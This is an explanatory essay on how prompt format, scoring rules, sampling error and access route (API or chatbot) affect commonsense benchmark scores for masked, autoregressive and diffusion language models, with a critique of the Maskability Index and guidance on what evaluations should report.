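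Kocijan and colleagues report that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of them in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for the narrow problem of resolving pronouns without solving the problem of understanding. They add that a fine-tuned model may be able to use its knowledge only in the task it was trained on. For example, it might use the fact that small objects fit into large containers when it resolves a pronoun but not when it plans how to pack a box. They also found that models that choose the right noun often fail to pick the right explanation for the choice.

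GPT-3's score of 88.3% is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because GPT-3 was not fine-tuned on pronoun problems. However, Elazar and colleagues point out that its training text included some of the Winograd questions. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the case against fine-tuned models does not cover such systems, but they doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can test common sense adequately. They suggest longer tasks, such as reading a whole document and answering open questions about it, and accept that these would be much harder to mark.

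## Is the same format fair to models trained with different objectives?

The ranking of BERT and RoBERTa reversed when Liu and colleagues changed the format of their Winograd questions, although both models were trained to fill in masks. A format change is even more likely to affect models with different objectives differently, because a prompt can resemble one model's training task and not the other's. For example, "A hammer is used for" followed by a mask symbol resembles BERT's training inputs, while an autoregressive model's training is much closer to continuing the sentence without the symbol.

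Giving both models the same prompt rules out differences in wording, but it doesn't make the task equally familiar to both. These invented scores show how much that could matter:

| Model | Prompt with a blank | Prompt to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | 70 | 55 |
| Autoregressive | 60 | 68 |

The masked model leads by 10 points with the blank and trails by 13 with the prompt to continue. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the format depends on the model. Its size is the change in the gap between the models, here 10 − (−13) = 23 points. With no interaction, switching formats would change both scores by the same amount. An interaction can also leave the ranking unchanged. If the autoregressive model scored 50 on the prompt to continue, the masked model would lead by 10 points with the blank and by 5 with the prompt.

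### The Maskability Index

In *The Maskability Index*, Pouramini and Afsharizadeh (2026) propose a way to predict which of these two prompts will suit a given kind of commonsense knowledge. They tested T5-base, a small version of Google's span-filling model, which they say also had some left-to-right training. Their data comes from ATOMIC 2020, a collection of everyday inferences. Each entry has a starting event or object, a relation and an answer, such as "PersonX works as a waitress", "because she intends" and "to earn money". The model has to write the answer.

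With a prefix prompt, the model continues the text after the relation, while with a masked prompt, it fills in a marker that replaces the answer. The published templates put the answer last, so the two prompts seem to differ by little more than the marker.

The index builds on DepthRank, a measure that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Alleviating the Knowledge-Language Inconsistency*, devised for facts that people rarely state outright. Few writers bother to say that a whale is located at the ocean. For an answer with $k$ tokens,

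$$\text{DepthRank} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{rank}(t_i \mid h, r, t_{<i}),$$

where $h$ is the starting event, $r$ the relation, and the rank is the position of the correct token $t_i$ when the model's whole vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable. For "to earn money" after a prefix prompt, T5-base ranks the three tokens 1, 53 and 1, so DepthRank is 55/3, or 18.33. For "to make money" the ranks are 1, 7 and 1, and DepthRank is 3.

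The Maskability Index is the share by which the masked prompt lowers the average DepthRank of a relation:

$$\text{MI} = \frac{\text{DR}_{\text{prefix}} - \text{DR}_{\text{masked}}}{\text{DR}_{\text{prefix}}}.$$

A positive value means the correct tokens rank higher with the masked prompt. Pouramini and Afsharizadeh computed the index with five training examples per relation and recommended masked prompts when the index reaches 30%. To check this recommendation, they compared the model's written answers with reference answers using ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording, and BERTScore, which uses another language model to measure similarity of meaning. Each score cell gives the masked prompt's result, then the prefix prompt's.

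| Relation | Example | Index (%) | BERTScore | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtLocation | book: the library | 38.25 | 0.50 / 0.41 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| ObjectUse | hammer: building | 35.47 | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| CapableOf | athlete: running | 36.41 | 0.46 / 0.38 | 0.20 / 0.09 |
| HasProperty | car: being fast | 38.64 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.18 / 0.11 |
| FilledBy | watches something: the TV | 43.32 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.12 / 0.07 |
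| xAttr | teaches at a university: intelligent | 48.49 | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.08 |
| xIntent | eats vegetables: to be healthy | −65.74 | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.40 / 0.43 |
| xNeed | attends the marathon: to train | 3.92 | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.38 |
| xWant | washes the car: to dry it | 19.15 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.32 |

### Does the index predict the better prompt?

For the six relations above the threshold, the masked prompt averages a BERTScore of 0.47 and the prefix prompt 0.40, which agrees with the index. A plausible reason is that T5 learned to replace a marker with a short run of tokens, and the answers to these six relations are mostly a word or two.

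The index is much less convincing in detail. For FilledBy, which has the second-highest value, the masked prompt leads on ROUGE but the two prompts tie on BERTScore. For the three relations with longer answers, the prefix prompt leads only slightly, averaging 0.50 against the masked prompt's 0.49. xWant falls below the 30% threshold, yet the masked prompt has the better ROUGE score. Pouramini and Afsharizadeh don't explain why they chose that threshold and didn't try it on any other relations.

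In the published figures, the index correlates at about 0.66 with the masked prompt's lead in BERTScore across all nine relations. Among the six relations with short answers, the correlation is about zero. Six relations are too few for a precise estimate, but this evidence suggests the index does little more than separate short answers from long ones, which a tester could do by counting words.

Averaging ranks may be part of the problem. T5-base ranks "exhausted" 1,672nd and "tired" 1,136th as descriptions of the waitress, and "hard working" has a DepthRank of 17, so the average is 942. If a masked prompt halved the first two figures and left the third unchanged, the average would fall to 474 and the index would be 50%, close to the reported value for xAttr. The model would still be very unlikely to write "exhausted" or "tired". Very common tokens also distort the average by lowering it,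 as Pouramini and Afsharizadeh acknowledge. Without "to", which is easy to predict, the DepthRank of "to earn money" would be 27 instead of 18.33.

Zhang and colleagues also found that DepthRank varies widely within a relation, which a single value per relation hides. The whale's location in the ocean is "deeper" than the Eiffel Tower's in Paris, for example, though both are AtLocation facts. The researchers computed the ranks with GPT-2, an autoregressive model, and the ranks correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of how deep a fact was. They then fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to tell true statements from false ones, and both generally did worse on facts that GPT-2 ranked as deep. Some wordings evidently lower scores for models of either kind without favoring one objective.

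The most serious limitation is that Pouramini and Afsharizadeh tested two formats on only one model, T5-base. This fills one row of the two-by-two table, so they could not measure whether the effect of format depends on the objective. A more informative experiment would train the same architecture on the same text, once to fill in spans and once to predict the next token, and compute the index for both models. If the index reflects the match between prompt and objective, it should drop sharply for the model trained on next-token prediction. If it mainly reflects answer length, the same relations should rank highest for both models.

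The index may not save much work. Computing it takes both templates and a set of reference answers, and a tester who has those can run both prompts on a small sample and see which does better.

### Training in a matching format

Some models get extra training before a test, and the format of that training can also match the pre-training objective. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-training Text-to-Text Transformers for Concept-Centric Common Sense*, taught T5-base to tell real sentences from scrambled ones, such as "tree grows on the apple". They set up the task in three ways, then fine-tuned each model on the benchmarks as usual. The scores are averages of three runs.

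| Extra training | CommonsenseQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.88 | 68.14 |
| Judge one sentence true or false | 62.24 | 67.81 |
| Give the number of the real sentence | 62.21 | 68.82 |
| Write out the real sentence | 62.73 | 70.67 |

Writing out the sentence worked best. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because it is closest to T5's pre-training, in which the model also writes out missing text, and to the format they used for fine-tuning. It led by about six questions on CommonsenseQA and by 34 questions, or 1.85 points, on PIQA. The PIQA lead is stronger evidence but still not overwhelming, because the winning format's scores had a standard deviation of about a point between runs.

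A simpler explanation is that the better format may have supplied more training per example, because a model that writes out a sentence gets feedback on every token and a model that gives a number gets much less. Since the benchmark format stayed the same throughout, the experiment doesn't directly show which format is fairest at test time.

Pouramini and Faili (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Objectives*, turn the idea into a general method. They identify the objective that suits a task, train the model further on task-related text with that objective, and write templates to match. They report relative gains of over 120% compared with conventional methods when there are few labeled examples. Relative gains can look large when the starting score is low. With 30 examples, their method reaches 52.5% on CommonsenseQA. If the 120% gain applied there, the conventional method would have scored about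 24%, barely better than guessing. Because the method combines new templates with extra training, the gain can't be credited to the format alone.

### Keeping the prompt identical

Other researchers give every model the same text. Earlier tests of factual knowledge each suited only one type of objective. LAMA, a widely used test, has the model fill in a single mask, which rules out autoregressive models. A later test, KAMEL, requires a written answer, which rules out BERT. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) put each possible answer into a complete statement, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and have the model score all the statements. Both types of model get the same statements, but the scoring rule is the chain rule for autoregressive models and Kauf and Ivanova's corrected pseudo-log-likelihood for masked ones.

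Wiland and colleagues tested 22 models and saw a slight advantage for masked models over autoregressive models of similar size. BERT-base, with 109 million parameters, scored 18.4%, compared with 13.5% for the smallest GPT-2 and 16.4% for OPT-125M, which are both autoregressive. Guessing would give 4.7%. These released models were trained on different texts, so the lead may have nothing to do with the objective. The researchers also point out that their test covers facts about named people, places and works, not common sense.

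When Wiland and colleagues replaced "The capital of … is …" with "… has its governmental seat in …", BERT-base's accuracy on that relation fell by roughly 80%, while Llama 2's did not fall. The effect of the format clearly depended on the model, but the training objective may not be the cause. Llama 2 is also far larger, and they suspect that BERT's accuracy fell because it learned mainly from Wikipedia, which has a narrow range of styles. As a safeguard, they wrote three templates for each relation. Averaged over all 60 relations, the choice of template mattered little, with a reported spread of 1.3 points or less for every model.

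Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also kept the scoring the same in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model*. They compared an autoregressive model, a LLaDA-style masked diffusion model and their own design, Cola DLM, which first generates a numerical representation of the text and then converts it into words. All three had about 2 billion parameters and were trained on the same text. For HellaSwag and Social IQa, each model saw two solved examples and a list of lettered options, and had to write out the text of the right option. The prompts, examples and rules for matching answers were identical, and only the way each model generates text differed.

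The comparison did not use likelihoods because Cola DLM's are a poor guide to what it writes. In one sample, it correctly produced "her" after "a notebook pressed against", but its estimated likelihood implied a perplexity of about 690 million for that word. To write "her", the model only has to produce any representation in the region that decodes to that word. To get a good likelihood, it also has to assign the right probability around one particular point in that region. Comparing likelihoods would have put Cola DLM at a severe disadvantage for reasons that hardly affect its writing.

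The shared format can also produce scores below chance. When Guo and colleagues compared versions of Cola DLM, accuracy on Social IQa ranged from 4.9% to 23.6%, while guessing among the three options would give 33.3%. Presumably, many responses matched none of the options. Guo and colleagues attribute the low scores to the demanding format and argue that the trends with more training are still informative. The trends are informative, but rising scores in this range could partly reflect a model learning to copy an option from the list, which has little to do with knowing how people behave.

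Models given the same prompt can still be treated unequally. Guo and colleagues chose Cola DLM's guidance strength and other settings using test-set samples from Social IQa and two other benchmarks, all of which are in the final comparison. They don't describe a similar search for the autoregressive model or the LLaDA-style one.

### Which policy answers which question?

From the invented scores at the start, testers could accurately report three different results, depending on the format they chose. If both models fill in the blank, the masked model leads by 10 points. If both continue the prompt, the autoregressive model leads by 13 points. If each model uses its better format, the masked model leads by 2 points, 70 to 68.

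Testing two models with the same format shows which does better when people use both in the same way, which a developer needs to know before putting a model behind a fixed prompt. It also keeps the tester from favoring a model by choosing a prompt for it. Using the same format is the natural choice for testing a change in architecture or training data while the objective stays the same, because the format then matches both versions' training about equally well. When the objectives differ, the gap in scores reflects both what the models know and how well the format suits them.

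Testing each model in its best format shows how much it can do when the test suits it. This is usually the better way to measure everyday knowledge, since a model that fails in one format may succeed in another, as Falcon 7B did on CommonsenseQA. But every model should get the same number of formats to choose from, and the tester should make the choice on questions separate from those used for scoring. Choosing a format for each question is even riskier, as Lee and colleagues' classifier showed.

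For a fair comparison, the formats must also present the same task, which they don't if only one model is given the answer options. Moving a blank or adding a marker is a smaller change and easier to defend as a fair way to adapt the format to a model's training objective.

The best way to find out whether the objective affects what a model learns is to test matched models in every format and publish all the scores. If one model trails in every format, including those closest to its own training, the format probably isn't the reason. The purely masked models in *Dual-objective Language Models* nearly fit this pattern when little of the training text is repeated, because they trailed even under two-way scoring. The purely autoregressive models did poorly under two-way scoring but well from left to right, so the format could explain their poor results.

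Parts of the table will often be blank, because BERT can't write a free response as a chatbot does and closed systems rarely allow cloze scoring. A tester may then have only one format that works for every model, and it may suit some of them badly. Solved examples in the prompt can narrow the difference, as they did for Mistral Small on HellaSwag, but only for models that can learn from them.

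## When can two reported scores be compared?

Nie and colleagues' table puts iLLaDA 6.1 points ahead of LLaDA on HellaSwag, but the two scores come from different papers. They measured iLLaDA's 76.6% with their confidence rule and copied LLaDA's 70.5% from *Large Language Diffusion Models*, which used the variational bound and no solved examples. When both models are scored with the bound, the lead is 3.8 points, provided that the prompts match too.

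Nie and colleagues report the confidence rule's effect only for iLLaDA, but LLaDA might also gain from it. If LLaDA gained 2.3 points, as iLLaDA did, iLLaDA's lead would be 3.8 points under either rule. If LLaDA gained nothing, a lead of 3.8 points under the other rule and a lead of 6.1 under the confidence rule would both be correct.

The copied score also depends on which version of the paper it comes from. According to *Evaluation*, the notes that accompany LLaDA's testing code, the same weights score 70.5% without guidance and 72.5% with it. Guidance is a technique that exaggerates the question's influence on the answer. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, reported the guided scores, but the October 2025 version reports the unguided ones, which the developers consider fairer to autoregressive models. If Nie and colleagues had copied from the February version, their table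 would have shown a lead of 4.1 points.

### One rival, two sets of scores

There is a bigger problem with the scores for Qwen2.5 7B, the autoregressive model in the same table. Nie and colleagues copied them from the developers of Dream, another diffusion model, while *Large Language Diffusion Models* copied scores from Qwen's own developers.

| Benchmark | iLLaDA | Qwen2.5, from Dream's developers | Qwen2.5, from Qwen's developers |
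|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 76.6 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.8 | 51.5 | 63.7 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 71.9 | 74.2 |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 63.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 |

On average, iLLaDA scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5 when compared with the first set of Qwen2.5 scores, but more than 5 points lower when compared with the second. Qwen's developers put 25 solved examples in the prompt for ARC-Challenge and 10 for HellaSwag, which may explain some of the difference. The claim that iLLaDA matches Qwen2.5 therefore depends on whose measurements of Qwen2.5 are used.

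### Sampling error

A score would also change if the benchmark contained different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that someone could have written. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error from this sampling, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

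The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The accuracies in this table are typical values, chosen for illustration.

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 75% | 0.4 | ±0.8 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 78% | 1.0 | ±1.9 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 75% | 1.2 | ±2.4 |
| Winograd sentences | 273 | 90% | 1.8 | ±3.6 |
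| *Global PIQA*, one language | 100 | 85% | 3.6 | ±7.0 |

The formula treats the prompt, format and scoring rule as fixed. On HellaSwag, iLLaDA scores 74.3% with the bound and 76.6% with the confidence rule. Each score has a margin of about 0.8 points, and neither range contains the other score. A million similar questions would cut the margin to less than 0.1 points but would not narrow the gap between the two rules, so a small error bar on a large benchmark can give a false impression of precision.

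The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and it can understate the standard error when they are not. Miller reports that on a set of math problems translated into several languages, the standard error for one of Anthropic's models was 0.86 points by the simple formula and 1.62 after a correction for the translations. A model that fails a problem in English will often fail it in French too, so the translations add less information than new problems would.

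One half of *Global PIQA* has the same structure, with 103 questions, each in 131 languages. Gemma 4 31B averages 82.4% on this half, and the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.3 points. The standard error would be 3.8 points if the model got each question either right in every language or wrong in every language, and the real value lies between these two figures.

Related questions can also make a score more precise. RoBERTa scored 54.9% on 144 pairs of WinoGrande sentences, usually getting exactly one sentence of a pair right. The simple formula gives that score a standard error of 2.9 points. Counting by pairs lowers it to 1.6, because the errors within a pair tend to cancel.

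### Comparing scores on the same questions

Two models usually find many of the same questions hard. If a benchmark happens to contain a lot of hard questions, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes less than either score. The standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. With similar scores and a correlation of 0.5, this paired comparison is as precise as an unpaired one with twice as many questions.

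iLLaDA's 3.8-point lead over LLaDA on HellaSwag is about six standard errors even without pairing the results by question, so sampling error cannot explain it. Pairing matters more for iLLaDA's 1.3-point gain (24 questions) from the confidence rule on PIQA. The same model answered the same questions with and without the rule, so the two sets of results are probably highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would be 0.6 points, less than half the gain. If the two scores were treated as independent, it would be 1.4 points, and the gain would look like noise.

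The gain is statistically significant at the 5% level if the correlation is above about 0.77, which means that fewer than about 150 questions are answered correctly under only one of the two rules. Nie and colleagues published only the percentages, so readers can't check this. Miller recommends that papers comparing models report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. A file with each model's result on every question would let readers compute all three, even for models in different papers.

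### Separating the model from the format

To see how much of a difference belongs to the model, a tester can run several models in several formats on the same questions and split each result into parts:

$$s_{mfi} = \mu + M_m + F_f + I_i + (MF)_{mf} + (MI)_{mi} + (FI)_{fi} + e_{mfi}.$$

Here $s_{mfi}$ is 1 if model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly in format $f$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $M$, $F$ and $I$ are the effects of the model, the format and the item. The two-letter terms are interactions, such as $(MF)$ for a format that suits one model better than another. The remainder $e$ includes randomness in how the model generates its answer.

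Subtracting one model's average from another's in the same format removes $F$, $I$ and $(FI)$, because both models share them. Adding questions shrinks the contributions of $(MI)$ and $e$ but not that of $(MF)$, which is the same for every question in the test. Averaging out $(MF)$ requires testing in more formats.

This interaction can be large, as in the two models whose order on HellaSwag reversed between formats in Lee and colleagues' tests. The scores of Llama-3.1-8B (78.8% cloze, 53.8% symbol) and Qwen3-8B-Base (76.7% and 85.5%) split as follows:

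| Part | Size in points | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ±7.4 | 38% |
| Format | ±4.05 | 12% |
| Model and format together | ±8.45 | 50% |

Half of the variance among the four scores comes from the interaction between model and format, and well under 1% comes from sampling error. The two models were picked because their order reverses when the format changes, so these shares are not typical, but they show how a test in a single format could mislead readers about both models.

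A tester could add the scoring rule to the equation as another factor, but could not test every combination of objective and rule. BERT, for instance, has no chain-rule score, and a purely autoregressive model was not trained with masks. For such models, statistics cannot fully separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the scoring rule.

### What shared standards settle

Many testers use the LM Evaluation Harness, which supplies the questions, the prompt templates and the code that turns log-probabilities into accuracy. The model's developers still have to provide the log-probabilities. An autoregressive model has only one way to compute them, but a diffusion model's developers must choose a rule for estimating them, a number of random draws and a guidance strength. LLaDA's scores of 70.5% and 72.5% differ even though both come from the harness.

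Different testing programs can also give the same model different scores. The notes in *Evaluation* compare the harness with OpenCompass, using the same LLaDA base model and generation settings. The model scored 70.0% and 71.9% on grade-school math problems, and 45.0% and 47.3% on a collection of reasoning tasks. On HellaSwag, the tuned LLaDA scored 74.6% with the developers' internal program and 75.3% with OpenCompass. This 0.7-point difference is only about 70 questions, but it is at least as large as iLLaDA's average lead over Qwen2.5.

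OLMES goes further by fixing the solved examples and the correction for each benchmark. Because it reports the higher of the cloze and symbol scores, two models' HellaSwag scores can come from different formats. This is reasonable for estimating what each model can do, but it makes the gap between their scores harder to interpret. OLMES's rules suit autoregressive models and don't specify, for example, how many mask tokens to use with a masked model.

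Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the standard error beside each score, and the number of groups when questions are related, but does not require testing a second format. *FIN-bench-v2* provides a second format for its Finnish tasks.

### The same model in a chatbot

A closed model's score can also depend on how the tester reaches the model. Developers usually measure scores through an API, which lets other programs query the model, while most people use a chatbot. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through both the API and the chatbot to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine benchmarks, ran each prompt five times in a fresh chat, and graded all the replies with the same program.

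Scores were on average 3.4 points higher through the API than in the chatbot. The gap was 0.9 points on HellaSwag, which is small enough to be chance, and 5.3 on WinoGrande. Some rankings also changed. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but Haiku led by 89.0% to 88.3% in the chatbot. The correlation between the two rankings of the seven systems was 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.50 on WinoGrande, where 1 would mean the same order.

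Queries through a chatbot are slow, so Wang and colleagues used only 93 HellaSwag questions and 133 WinoGrande questions, which an earlier project had selected as especially informative. Haiku's lead over Sonnet in the chatbot amounts to about one question. The 95% interval for the average WinoGrande gap, 4.0 to 6.7 points, may also be too narrow, because the researchers resampled the questions separately for each system, as if the systems had answered different questions. If several chatbots had trouble with the same few questions, the study has less evidence than that method assumes.

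One system accounts for much of the WinoGrande result. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT, and excluding it lowers the average gap to 3.1 points. The standard error of its gap over the five runs was 4.9 points, though one would expect about 1.4 from how often its answers to the same question changed between runs. Something may have affected entire runs, such as a change in the model version. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of which account they used, but they could not see which version ChatGPT was running, and they name this as a central limitation.

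They also tried to reproduce the chatbots' behavior through the API. Changing the sampling settings made no significant difference to accuracy. Adding the hidden instructions that each chatbot is thought to use, taken from versions circulating online, reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. On HellaSwag, the instructions greatly widened the gap for GPT-5.3 Instant, which scored 91.3% in ChatGPT, 88.3% through the plain API and 63.0% through the API with the instructions added. The circulated instructions may be outdated or incomplete, but the drop shows that text left out of a results table can change a score substantially.

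Wang and colleagues compare the gap to a change of model version. GPT-5.4 Thinking loses an average of 5.0 points in the chatbot, while GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning differ by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark. The 4.5-point average ignores direction, however. The newer model did better on one benchmark and worse on the other eight, for a net loss of 1.3 points. The comparison gives a sense of the gap's size, but it doesn't mean that using the chatbot is like going back one version.

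### What to report, and what a reader can conclude

Someone who wants to compare a score with others needs to know:

- the exact model, whether it is a base or tuned version, and whether the tester used its weights, an API or a chatbot
- the format, the full prompt and the number of solved examples
- the scoring rule and any correction for length or prior probability, and for masked and diffusion models also the number of masks or draws, the order of unmasking and the guidance strength
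- the questions used and the result on each one
- the other settings the tester tried, and which questions decided between them
- for a copied score, the source, its version and the settings used there.

If two evaluations differ only in the model, their scores are directly comparable, and a paired standard error shows whether the choice of questions could explain the difference. For example, Cetin and colleagues trained sparse and ordinary models and tested both in the same way. Their result applies only to the format they used, but a format is unlikely to favor one of two models that differ so little.

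Models need to be re-run under the same settings if a setting that could plausibly explain the gap between their scores differs or isn't reported. This applies to the size of iLLaDA's lead over LLaDA, and even more to LLaDA's own ARC-Challenge scores of 45.9% for the base model and 88.5% for the tuned one. The base model was scored on the likelihoods it assigned to the answers, while the tuned model wrote a response of up to 512 tokens, so the 42.6-point difference can't be taken as the effect of tuning.

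Re-running a test can take less compute than the original run. On HellaSwag, the confidence rule needs less than a quarter as many passes through the network as LLaDA's developers used for the bound. LLaDA's weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware could test whether the model gains as much from the rule as iLLaDA does.

When re-running isn't possible, a large gap may still support a ranking. Qwen2.5 has published HellaSwag scores of 79.0% and 80.2%, and LLaDA has 70.5% and 72.5%. Qwen2.5 leads in every pairing, by 6.5 to 9.7 points, so a reader can be fairly confident that it scores higher, but not about the size of the gap. iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 can't be ranked on their average across eight benchmarks, because their order depends on which set of Qwen2.5 scores the reader uses.
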